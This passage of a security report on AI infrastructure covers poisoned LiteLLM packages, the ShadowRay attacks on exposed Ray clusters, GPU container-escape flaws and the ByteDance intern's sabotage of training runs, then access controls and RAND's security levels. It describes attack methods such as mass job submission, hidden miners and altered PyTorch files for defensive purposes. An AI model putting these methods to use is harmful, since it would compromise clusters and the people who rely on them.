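The publisher's defences protect users only while the publisher controls the pipeline. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing in 2024, and its first two malicious versions came from the genuine workflow with valid attestations. The last two were uploaded with a leftover token and had no attestations, so a user who required attestations would have rejected them. In October 2026, an attestation from LiteLLM's pipeline would have correctly identified the workflow that built the malware. If the attestation had also recorded the source repository, a user or program that compared the exact name could have detected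 the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI".

Removing standing credentials from build jobs would have stopped the March attack and kept the October attacker from getting the two maintainers' tokens. It would not have protected the owner's token, which was in the Agent Platform and gave enough access on its own to carry out the October attack.

A software bill of materials can shorten the clean-up after a poisoned package is installed, though it can't prevent the installation. An organisation that keeps one for every product can search for version 1.107.0 instead of inspecting each machine. It may still overlook a build job that installed LiteLLM for a few minutes and then deleted it, and such jobs often hold the most valuable credentials. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that search the logs of past build jobs for the malicious versions.

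Comparing a package with its public source code is less common than any of these defences, but it might have exposed both LiteLLM attacks. In March, the attackers had not changed the source code on GitHub, so `litellm_init.pth` was in the package but not in the repository. In October, the code came from a different repository. The comparison could also have exposed the first two Ultralytics versions. After the March attack, LiteLLM used this method to confirm that 20 earlier PyPI releases were clean. If PyPI or an independent service did the same for popular packages before releasing them, an attacker would have to put the malicious code in the public repository, where other people could see it. Packages with compiled parts are harder to compare because the checker has to rebuild those parts and get the same result.

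The easiest useful combination for a team that trains models is a lock file with hashes and a waiting period for updates, with an exception for urgent fixes. Both work even if the publisher has lost control of its pipeline. A project that publishes packages should also adopt trusted publishing and revoke its old tokens, because its mistakes can affect thousands of other organisations.

### A scanner is a dependency too

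The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran to make its releases safer. Snyk notes that the campaign focused on tools with broad access to automated systems. Security scanners fit that description because people install them in many pipelines and tend to grant them whatever access they request.

A vulnerability scanner has to read a project's code and its list of dependencies. It doesn't need the token that publishes the finished package. Many pipelines store credentials as environment variables, settings that every program in the same job can read, so a scanner may have access to the token even though nobody meant to give it any. The remedy is least privilege:

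- The scanner runs in its own job, with permission to read the code but no publishing or cloud credentials.
- The project specifies the scanner by commit hash and reviews each update before adopting it. The scanner can still download new vulnerability records every day, since those are data and not part of the program.
- The job can connect only to the few addresses it needs, which makes it harder for a malicious version to send anything out.
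- The release job receives the scanner's report but none of its files, so a compromised scanner can't alter the package.

Some scanners need more access. A scanner that checks cloud settings has to log in to the cloud account, and one that examines private Docker images has to download them. A read-only credential that expires after the scan is enough for either. The same restrictions suit tools that scan model files, which also have to open files that may be malicious.

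They suit AI coding agents as well. LiteLLM's Agent Platform only needed to propose changes to certain repositories. If its token had been limited to that task, the attacker who found the master key could still have submitted bad code for review, but could not have switched off the release controls or taken the maintainers' tokens so easily.

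## Training clusters left open: Ray and shared GPU machines

Some training clusters run commands for anyone who can reach them over the network, so an attacker doesn't need a poisoned package or a stolen credential. The best-documented cases involve Ray, an open-source framework maintained by Anyscale.

### What Ray does

Ray spreads Python programs over many machines. Suppose a researcher wants to train a small model with 200 settings, and each run takes an hour on one GPU. With a single GPU, this would take more than eight days. If she marks her training function as a Ray task, Ray can divide the runs among 50 GPUs and finish in four hours. One machine, the head node, assigns the work, and the worker nodes carry it out. According to its PyPI page, Ray also includes libraries for preparing data, reinforcement learning and serving finished models.

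She can also submit a complete program, called a job, through a web interface on the head node. The request includes the command that starts the program, which Ray runs on the cluster. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in authentication for this interface, so anyone who could reach it could submit their own command. An open job interface therefore amounts to remote code execution by design.

Ray's maintainers warn in their documentation that anyone who can access the relevant network ports can run arbitrary code on the cluster. They add that Ray exchanges Python objects using cloudpickle, an extended form of pickle, so the job interface isn't the only way to run code there.

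### A disputed vulnerability

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox reported the open job interface to Anyscale in August 2023. The issue received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 that November, with a severity score of 9.8. Two days after the CVE entry was published, Anyscale wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of five reported problems, and it described all five as bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It left the job interface unchanged. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* marks the entry "Disputed" and gives Anyscale's position that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

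Attackers first exploited the flaw in September 2023, before the CVE entry came out, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. In March 2024 Oligo, which later reported the copied flaw in inference servers, described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers used open Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials and data. SensorsTechForum's *CVE-2023-48022* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that Oligo put the number of compromised servers in the thousands, while Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. Both could be true, since people who don't know their cluster is open are unlikely to report an intruder.

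### The campaign of November 2025

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a larger campaign by a different group, which may have been active since September 2024. Its attacks worked roughly as follows:

1. The attackers sent a small job to many Ray servers, telling each one to contact an address they controlled. Any server that did so would also run their other commands.
2. A second job counted the cluster's processors and GPUs.
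3. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their malware on every machine in the cluster.
4. The infected machines checked for new versions of the malware every 15 minutes.
5. Some infected clusters searched the internet for more open Ray servers.

Ray is designed to send code to all of its worker nodes, so the attackers did not have to break into each one. Leftover comments in their scripts suggest that a language model wrote much of the code.

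The attackers also hid their work by using only about 60% of the available processors and giving their programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed GPU use at 0% while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory, so it is safer to measure GPU use and network traffic outside Ray as well.

Taking down the attackers' accounts barely slowed them. GitLab removed the repository that distributed the malware on 5 November, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked their new account a week later, and they opened another within two hours.

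The attackers mostly took computing power. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimate the price of an Nvidia A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so a single hijacked GPU could cost its owner about $26,000 to $35,000 a year. The attackers also stole the password for a production database, which gave them full control of it. On another server they could reach a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, though Lumelsky and Elbaz don't establish that the attackers copied it. The same access would have let them alter a model or its training data.

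Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and does not measure how many servers attackers had taken over. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attacks. The size of the increase is uncertain because a caption in the same report calls it tenfold, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

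### Two years to add a token

In 2023, Anyscale promised to add authentication to a future release of Ray as an extra layer of defence, according to Plushcap's summary of Anyscale's post. Ray 2.52.0 added it on 26 November 2025, about a week after the report on the second campaign. The cluster and all its users share a secret piece of text called a token, and Ray rejects requests that don't include it.

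The new feature was off by default, which led to another CVE. VulnCheck gave CVE-2025-34351, the insecure default in version 2.52.0, a severity score of 9.3. Ray's developers have since changed the default in stages:

| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Not available |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 (October 2026) and 2.60 | On by default for local clusters; operators must turn it on for remote and multi-machine clusters |
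| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

In late November 2026 the newest Ray release on PyPI was 2.60.1, so the large clusters that attract attackers most were still open by default. According to Ray's documentation for the intermediate versions, Ray turns authentication on at the head node if a token already exists there, but a worker node doesn't use the token unless the operator also changes a setting. Without that change the worker can't join the cluster, and a hurried operator might respond by turning authentication off.

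According to Ray's newer documentation, as of version 2.61 the command that starts a head node fails if there is no token, and a misconfigured machine never falls back to an unauthenticated connection. Operators can still turn authentication off, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

Old versions will remain in use for some time. pepy.tech's *ray* page from autumn 2026 lists the eight most downloaded versions of the previous quarter, all between 2.53.0 and 2.58.0. They made up just over half of all downloads, and all left authentication off by default. Automated systems made some of these downloads, so the counts don't show how many clusters were open.

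### Network security or safe defaults

Like PyTorch's policy on its distributed features, Anyscale's original position is reasonable because the software exists to run its users' code. Firewalls and private networks can keep strangers away from the whole cluster, including parts that a login page on the dashboard would not cover. Ray's token is also a fairly weak barrier on its own, because it never expires and, without encryption, crosses the network in readable form. Ray's maintainers therefore still tell users not to put a cluster directly on the internet without encryption.

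This design depends on every operator reading the documentation and configuring the network correctly. Setting Ray to listen on 0.0.0.0, which means every network the machine is connected to, can be enough to remove the protection. The exposure counts suggest that many operators made such a mistake or never knew they had to guard against it.

Running Ray only on a laptop did not always keep it safe either. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page send commands to Ray through the browser of a developer who visited it. Ray tried to block browser requests by checking the identifying information sent with them, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that information. The attacker also had to make the browser treat the page and the local Ray server as the same site. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. In August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal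 agencies three days to deal with it. GajShield reports that the security company Bitsight found an error in one botnet's version of the attack that should have made it fail, so some of the recorded attempts were probably harmless.

Writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) says a token would have stopped this attack because the web page could neither read nor guess it. Saglam calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other". This is a considerable change from 2023 and settles most of the practical dispute. Safe defaults take little effort on a single machine, where Ray creates the token automatically. On a large cluster, somebody has to copy the token to every machine, but that is much less work than cleaning up after an intrusion. Anyscale was right that Ray needs a private network, but this was a poor reason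 to leave the job interface open to everyone on it.

### Why scanners can pass over the flaw

Dependency scanners rely on version numbers, but CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record from Luxembourg's computer security centre, lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that uses this list would miss Ray 2.40.0, although that version's job interface was just as open. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail*, the record for the insecure default, has the same weakness because it lists only version 2.52.0.

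The OSV (2023) record for CVE-2023-48022 has a field marking it as disputed, and a team that wants fewer false alarms may set its scanner to hide disputed entries. Even if the scanner reports the flaw, it can't recommend a fixed version in the usual way, because for two years there was none. Snyk's *ray* page listed "No known security issues" for version 2.53.0, which still had authentication off by default.

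A version number also can't show whether a particular cluster is open. Ray 2.53.0 is reasonably safe with a token on a private network, but not without a token on a public address. Someone has to examine the configuration or try to connect from outside. Lumelsky and Elbaz go too far when they write that code scanners and misconfiguration tools can't detect these attacks. They themselves recommend Anyscale's free tool for finding open Ray ports, and a simple search of configuration files can find `--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0`. Saglam advises also checking old container images, build machines and long-running notebooks, where outdated copies of Ray are easy to overlook.

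### What a container separates

A cluster that admits only paying customers or known colleagues still has to isolate them from one another. Many operators do this with containers. Linux gives each container its own view of the file system, running processes and network, and can limit its memory and processor time. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it a stronger barrier.

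GPUs complicate this separation. A program that uses an Nvidia GPU needs access to the device and to driver libraries that match the host, the machine on which the container runs. The container can't fetch these itself because it is supposed to be isolated from the host's files, so Nvidia's Container Toolkit adds them while the container is starting. The toolkit runs on the host with root privileges, before all the container's restrictions are in place, and it has to handle files from the container image, which a stranger may have made. A mistake at this point can give the stranger control of the host.

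### Two escapes through the GPU helper

The security company Wiz found such a mistake, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024. The toolkit looked up certain library files in the container and later made them available in another folder. A malicious image could change what was there between the two steps and make the toolkit give the container access to the host's entire file system. This access was read-only, but the attacker could also reach the channel that controls Docker, the program that runs the containers, and use it to start a new container with full privileges.

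Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks one thing and then uses another. It is hard to fix completely. Nvidia's first patch left a bypass, now tracked as CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 fixed both flaws. The Hacker News (2025) rates their severity at 9.0 and 8.3. Wiz also got host files into gVisor, a sandbox that many operators use because it isolates programs more strictly than an ordinary container.

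CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz reported in May 2025, was simpler. The toolkit ran a helper program as root on the host, and that program inherited environment variables set by the container image. One standard Linux variable makes a program load extra code when it starts, so an image could supply its own code and have the helper run it with full control of the host. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attacker needed only a three-line file to build such an image. The flaw involved no memory error, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes would probably have missed it. A reviewer could have found it by listing everything that a root process receives from the image and checking that each item was safe.

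Nvidia's July 2025 security bulletin lists version 1.17.8 of the toolkit as the fix. A year later, Nvidia disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. OpenCVE's *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Race in NVIDIA Container Toolkit Enables Privilege Escalation* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.5 and records no exploitation. According to MITRE's record, CISA also found no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 when it assessed that flaw in July 2025.

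### What an escape means for other customers

Suppose two companies rent GPUs on the same machine from a cloud provider, and each runs its own container. Anyone who escapes from one container can read the other company's weights, training data and credentials, or change its model. The victim may have configured everything correctly, and it can't patch the provider's toolkit.

Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable at several cloud providers, and that in some cases an attacker could have gone beyond one machine to control a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers. Wiz's first announcement estimated that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. That figure covers environments with the vulnerable software, including many where outsiders could not choose which images to run.

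A company with its own machines is at risk if a researcher runs a container image from a public repository. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not help, because the researcher downloads the image herself. Wiz therefore advises operators to first patch the machines that run outsiders' images, whether or not those machines face the internet. An attacker who controls only a running Ray job would usually need a way to start a new container to exploit either flaw, because both take effect while a container is starting.

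### Protecting a shared cluster

For a Ray cluster, the most urgent step is to turn on token authentication and confirm that a request without the token fails. On Kubernetes, Ray's management software can create a random token and distribute it to the machines once the operator enables the feature. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform goes further, enforcing both network isolation and authentication for Ray clusters by default. Everyone normally shares one token, so token authentication keeps strangers out but does little to limit what legitimate users can do.

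Network segmentation divides a network into parts and permits only necessary traffic between them. The job interface should accept connections only from the machines that submit work, and remote users can reach it through an encrypted tunnel. This restriction would have blocked the ShadowRay attackers' first request. Segmentation would also reduce the danger from other open services, including the unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets in inference servers.

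Segmentation is less useful inside a single Ray cluster, because Ray's machines have to exchange code and data. An intruder who can submit a job can reach every machine in the cluster. Separate clusters for separate projects limit the damage, especially if each cluster has access only to the data it needs. The company with the 240 GB archive had connected a network drive with years of work to a server that was open to the internet.

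Restricting outgoing traffic can help if an intruder gets in. In the 2025 campaign, a list of permitted destinations would have blocked the mining service. Blocking unusual ports would not have been enough, because the miners used the same port as encrypted web traffic and downloaded their files from GitLab and GitHub. Many research teams need GitHub, but they could copy the repositories they use to an internal server and block the rest of the site.

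Wiz recommends separating customers who don't trust one another with at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, in addition to containers. If each customer has a separate virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, a container escape reaches only that customer's files. Giving each customer a separate physical machine is safer, because it also removes the risk of leaks through a shared GPU. It costs more, since one customer's idle GPUs can't run another's work, but that is easier to justify for valuable model weights than for a student's experiment.

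Patching is necessary, but it can't be the only protection. Nvidia published its bulletin on CVE-2025-23266 about two months after Wiz reported the flaw, and operators who promptly installed the first patch for CVE-2024-0132 were still vulnerable. Operators who can't update at once can block CVE-2025-23266 by turning off the affected feature. For the 2026 flaw, Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards, so operators have to install the new version.

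## The ByteDance sabotage case and limits on staff access

People who are allowed to use a training cluster can sabotage it. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with his own team's model training.

### What the company and the court have confirmed

The case became public that October, when posts on Chinese social media described an attack on more than 8,000 GPUs that had cost ByteDance millions of dollars, or tens of millions in some versions. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), ByteDance confirmed the interference but called these figures exaggerated. It also denied any effect on its online services or other commercial projects. Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* notes that the company did not give its own figure for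 the loss. Some posts had placed the intern in ByteDance's AI Lab, but Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* quotes the company as replying that he had worked only in its commercial technology team.

ByteDance gave its staff more detail in an internal notice on 5 November. According to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company wrote that the intern was unhappy with how his team shared out resources and had attacked the training of its research projects in June and July 2024 by writing and altering code, which wasted resources.

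Later that month a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against the intern, Tian Keyu. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). People inside ByteDance told iFeng that the company had first left the matter to Tian's university but sued because he kept denying responsibility.

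Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that the court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the forfeited wages are part of that sum or additional to it. If he is right, the award is also a poor measure of the damage he did. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in October 2026.

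### Two accounts of what happened

Tian gave his own version on a podcast on 12 October 2026. Within hours, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicted it, and five of them put their names to it. TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compares both with the company's notice:

| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
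| Target | The team's research projects | One other intern's jobs, about five times | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or froze the jobs | Altered weights and PyTorch files, and stopped processes |

Tian says he acted because the other intern was taking colleagues' GPUs and stopping their jobs, and because the team's leader had done nothing about it. He admits his response was wrong but insists he never touched anyone else's experiments.

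In its notice, ByteDance accuses Tian of altering code, which supports the colleagues on one important point. The notice does not support their claim that the sabotage began in March. The colleagues have first-hand knowledge, and iFeng found signs online that several of them had worked at ByteDance. But they are also the injured party, and they published their statement partly to warn investors, days after news that Tian's new company had raised nearly $30 million. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new claims when iFeng published its report.

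Tian says he was defending his colleagues, but freezing jobs would have done little for them, because a frozen job keeps its GPUs, while a stopped job frees them for other people. His story may also have changed. Yicai Global's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award* cites a person familiar with the case who said that Tian had blamed another intern in 2024, which Tian now denies.

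According to an early rumour, he used malware from Hugging Face, and PyTorch's developers mentioned the case when they made restricted loading the default. ByteDance has not confirmed that method. The colleagues allege that a checkpoint contained a back door, but most of the changes they describe required only a login and administrator rights. Restricted loading would therefore have prevented at most a small part of the alleged sabotage.

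### Why failed runs didn't look like sabotage

The colleagues say the first target was LlamaGen, an image generator trained on fewer than 100 GPUs. It relied on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a written prompt into numbers. They say Tian added random noise to the encoder's weights while keeping their overall size normal. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which warns that its account relies on one side, reports that LlamaGen then trained badly and that its lead developer spent weeks checking his own settings and the storage system. A fresh copy of the encoder from Hugging Face solved the problem, and nobody investigated further. Comparing the two copies' hashes would have shown that they differed.

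Goku, a much larger video-generation project, came next. At first its training broke down every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. The loss, a measure of the model's error, also kept jumping. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock.

Large training runs often fail without any sabotage. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) cites Meta's report on Llama 3, which trained on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A smaller cluster should fail less often, and Huxiu describes Goku's cluster as about 100 machines with several hundred GPUs. If it had 800 GPUs and each failed as often as Meta's, training would have been interrupted about every 63 hours.

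A failure every day or two would therefore not have stood out much, but one every two or three hours was more than 20 times the expected rate. That wouldn't prove sabotage, since a new project with untested code can crash far more often than a mature one. But a team that tracks its normal failure rate has reason to inspect the installed software sooner.

Poor results without a crash are even harder to explain. The loss can jump because of a learning rate that is too high, bad data or a faulty GPU, and a model may perform poorly because the idea behind it was bad. Engineers normally narrow down the cause by repeating a failed run with the same data in the same order. The colleagues allege that an altered PyTorch file made this impossible by changing the order every time. They also say that the code for limiting the size of each update let through oversized updates while reporting normal values.

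If that is true, the team was relying on measurements from software that someone had altered. Similarly, Ray's dashboard showed idle GPUs on a cluster where a hidden miner was running. A better test is to run the same job with a clean copy of all the software, on machines that only a few people can change. If the faults disappear, the team can compare the two installations file by file. The group doing this work should be small, because the colleagues say Tian attended the daily meetings about the failures and adjusted his code to avoid whatever the team planned to check next.

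On 30 July a teammate noticed strange code in PyTorch's data-loading files on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the owner had used that machine. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter that day because it had no direct evidence. On 31 July another colleague found a collection of suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder. By this account, the team found the cause in two days by reading the installed code and a login record, after months of experiments had failed to find it.

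### How the main restrictions work

Role-based permissions attach rights to a type of job instead of to each person. An administrator lists what each role may do with each resource, then assigns people to roles. The system checks the list whenever someone tries to use a resource. If a person leaves, the administrator removes one assignment instead of tracking down dozens of separate permissions.

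Some tasks need more access than an engineer's role allows. With temporary access, an engineer who has to repair a machine requests administrator rights on it and gives a reason. She might get them for two hours, after which the system removes them automatically.

With two-person approval, the system blocks an action until someone other than the requester approves it. The approval should apply to the hash of the code and settings, so any later edit cancels it. Neither person should be able to switch the rule off. The attacker got past LiteLLM's release controls in October 2026 by switching off such a rule.

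A laboratory can also separate the people who write code from those who launch large runs. A researcher tests her code on a few GPUs, and someone else starts the run on hundreds, using only the reviewed version. The researcher can't add an unreviewed change to that run, and the person who launches it can't change the code.

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours. To get a new one, a person or program has to prove its identity again, and the system checks that its role still permits the access. This limits how long an attacker can use a stolen credential, such as one taken from a build pipeline, but it doesn't stop an authorized employee, who can request another.

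Making shared checkpoints read-only protects work that others build on. Each training job saves its checkpoints under new names, and the storage system blocks any attempt to change or delete them. Anyone who wants a modified version has to save it separately. The job also records each checkpoint's hash so later users can confirm they have the same file.

Tamper-resistant logs send a copy of each event immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes. People who administer the cluster should not administer the log. Many such logs also link their entries with a hash function *H*. If *e*ᵢ is the entry at position *i*, the log stores

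*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Changing entry 5 changes *h*₅ and every hash after it, so anyone with a copy of the latest hash from before the edit can detect the change. But nobody can use the log to detect an event that a machine never reported.

### Permissions in a small laboratory

The table shows an invented laboratory, not ByteDance's actual settings. Its permissions are mostly sensible, but some go beyond what the role needs.

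| Role | Shared code | Training data | Checkpoints | Cluster scheduler | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Propose changes. Excessive: change installed software on shared machines | Read the project's data | Read. Excessive: change anyone's | Run small jobs. Excessive: stop anyone's jobs | Use own short-lived credential |
| Researcher | Propose and review changes | Read, and add new versions | Read, and save new ones. Excessive: change anyone's | Run medium-sized jobs, request large ones | Use own credential. Excessive: read the whole team's passwords |
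| Infrastructure engineer | Propose and review changes to cluster software | Excessive: read everything | None without a request | Manage the queue. Excessive: permanent administrator rights | Replace keys |
| Automated job | Read one approved version | Read one dataset | Read the starting checkpoint, save new ones | Report progress | Excessive: use a credential for the whole cloud account |

An AI agent that runs experiments would need limits like those of the automated job.

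The most dangerous access the intern had at ByteDance was the right to change installed software. The colleagues say Tian replaced PyTorch files using `sudo`, a command that runs programs with administrator rights, and then restored the files' original dates, owners and permissions, so anyone who checked only the dates would have seen nothing unusual. The laboratory could build one approved software image, make it read-only and let people log in only to machines they are using. It could also regularly compare the installed files with the hashes that came with the PyTorch package, as long as it keeps its own copy of the hashes where cluster users can't edit it.

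Other changes would have helped less:

| Change | Likely effect on the sabotage in this case |
|---|---|
| Interns can stop only their own jobs | Would block part of what Tian admits, unless he could still log in to the machine and stop the program there |
| Shared checkpoints are read-only | Would block changes to other people's files, but not a bad file from the person who supplies it |
| A second person launches large runs | Little effect if the approved code still runs on an altered copy of PyTorch |
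| Credentials are short-lived and limited | Little effect, because none of the accounts involves a stolen credential |
| Logs are tamper-resistant | Would not prevent the sabotage, but could link changes to a person much sooner |

Read-only files might not have protected LlamaGen because, according to Huxiu, the project used text features that Tian himself provided. If he was the rightful owner of the files, a rule against changing other people's work would not have stopped him. The encoder's users would have had to check it against the original on Hugging Face.

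A training run also depends on software outside the training script. A second person could approve every line of the researchers' code and still start the run on a machine with an altered PyTorch file, so the approval has to cover the whole software image. Even then, a reviewer may miss a small change that looks like an honest mistake, such as the missing dimension that PHOENIX found in PyTorch. The repository would still record who proposed the change.

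A quota for each person might have prevented the quarrel. Tian claims that the other intern used administrator rights to stop people's jobs. If the scheduler had enforced a fixed share of GPUs for each person and let people stop only their own jobs, that intern could not have taken the others' share. Tian would not have had the reason he gives for interfering, and interfering would have been harder.

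Cloud systems can help an operator find excessive access by comparing the permissions each account has with those it has used in recent months. But a large share of unused permissions doesn't necessarily mean great danger, because one broad role can include hundreds of harmless ones, and an emergency permission should normally stay unused. The comparison would probably also have missed the main problem in this case. If the colleagues are right, Tian used his administrator rights repeatedly, so they would have looked necessary.

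### What the restrictions cost

Waiting for approval can leave expensive machines idle. At Lumelsky and Elbaz's price for an A100, 800 GPUs that wait half an hour for approval cost $1,200 to $1,600, while three days of ruined training on them cost about $170,000 to $230,000. Goku used a different type of GPU, so these figures are rough. One wait before a large run costs little by comparison, but the same wait before every ten-minute experiment would be impractical. Researchers need to try many ideas quickly, including many that will fail, so it makes sense to let them run small jobs without approval.

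A read-only software image also hinders legitimate work, because some researchers need to modify PyTorch. They can build their own image and use it for their own jobs. This takes longer than editing a file on the machine, but it keeps unfinished changes out of other people's jobs and leaves a record of the software each job used.

People look for ways around rules that slow them down. If a request takes two days, a researcher may borrow a colleague's password, and soon the whole team is using the one account that has all the permissions. This is worse than giving each of them broad access, because the logs no longer show who did what. At ByteDance, the login record pointed to Tian only because he and the machine's owner had separate accounts. Staff may also copy checkpoints to an unprotected folder to edit them. A laboratory can reduce the temptation by approving low-risk requests automatically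 and tracking how long the others take.

Managers feel the same pressure, and LiteLLM's managers relaxed the release rules under it shortly before the October attack. If people will suspend a rule whenever they are busy, it should probably be less demanding from the start and apply to fewer actions.

Engineers need a separate way to get access in emergencies. If a storage system is failing at three in the morning, an engineer can't wait for her manager to wake up. She should be able to open an emergency account at once, and the system should alert several people, record everything she does and close the account after a few hours. Someone else can review the record the next day. A team spread across time zones, like the one that watched over Goku, can often do better by having a colleague who is already awake approve the request.

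Emergency access is particularly risky when sabotage caused the emergency, because someone who can make training crash every few hours keeps giving engineers, perhaps including himself, reasons to request administrator rights. After several unexplained failures, it would be safer to let fewer people get emergency access until the team has tested the job on clean machines.

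## Access limits at frontier AI laboratories

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have designed their access limits mainly to prevent theft of model weights, rather than sabotage of the kind ByteDance suffered. A company can't take back copied weights the way it can replace a stolen password. According to Google DeepMind (2025), anyone who has the weights can also remove most of a model's safeguards.

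### RAND's five security levels

The laboratories and their critics often describe security using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include exploiting flaws in machine learning software, poisoning dependencies, bribery and armed break-ins. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), defined by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

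| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Least privilege, logins with a second proof of identity, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, monitoring of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying difficult, comparison of machines with a clean reference copy, two independent layers of defence |
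| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, strict lists of permitted programs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 does, and it includes a comparison with a clean reference copy, which would probably have exposed the altered PyTorch files that ByteDance's staff described. But RAND includes this check to prevent theft, and its study leaves out the sabotage of models. A laboratory that reaches a high level therefore still has to consider separately who could alter its training.

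At SL4, a laboratory has to assume that its attackers know of many unreported flaws. It can no longer trust ordinary software to enforce the most important rules, so it enforces them in hardware. Confidential computing, for example, keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, where even the machine's administrator can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as the next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

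RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Among other things, it would restrict a laboratory to software it wrote itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. AI projects depend on so many outside packages that a laboratory would have to replace or remove much of the software its researchers normally use.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

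RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the methods and design knowledge that make models better. It lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge and defines five corresponding levels. Weights are files that a company can gather in one place, but RAND notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief may need only a short conversation or a look at someone's screen.

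Other researchers are trying to make SL5 achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, and its developers want to keep the standard compatible with productive research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in the United States. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

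### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic has published the most detailed list of controls. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) rules, which include protections for the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls Anthropic added.

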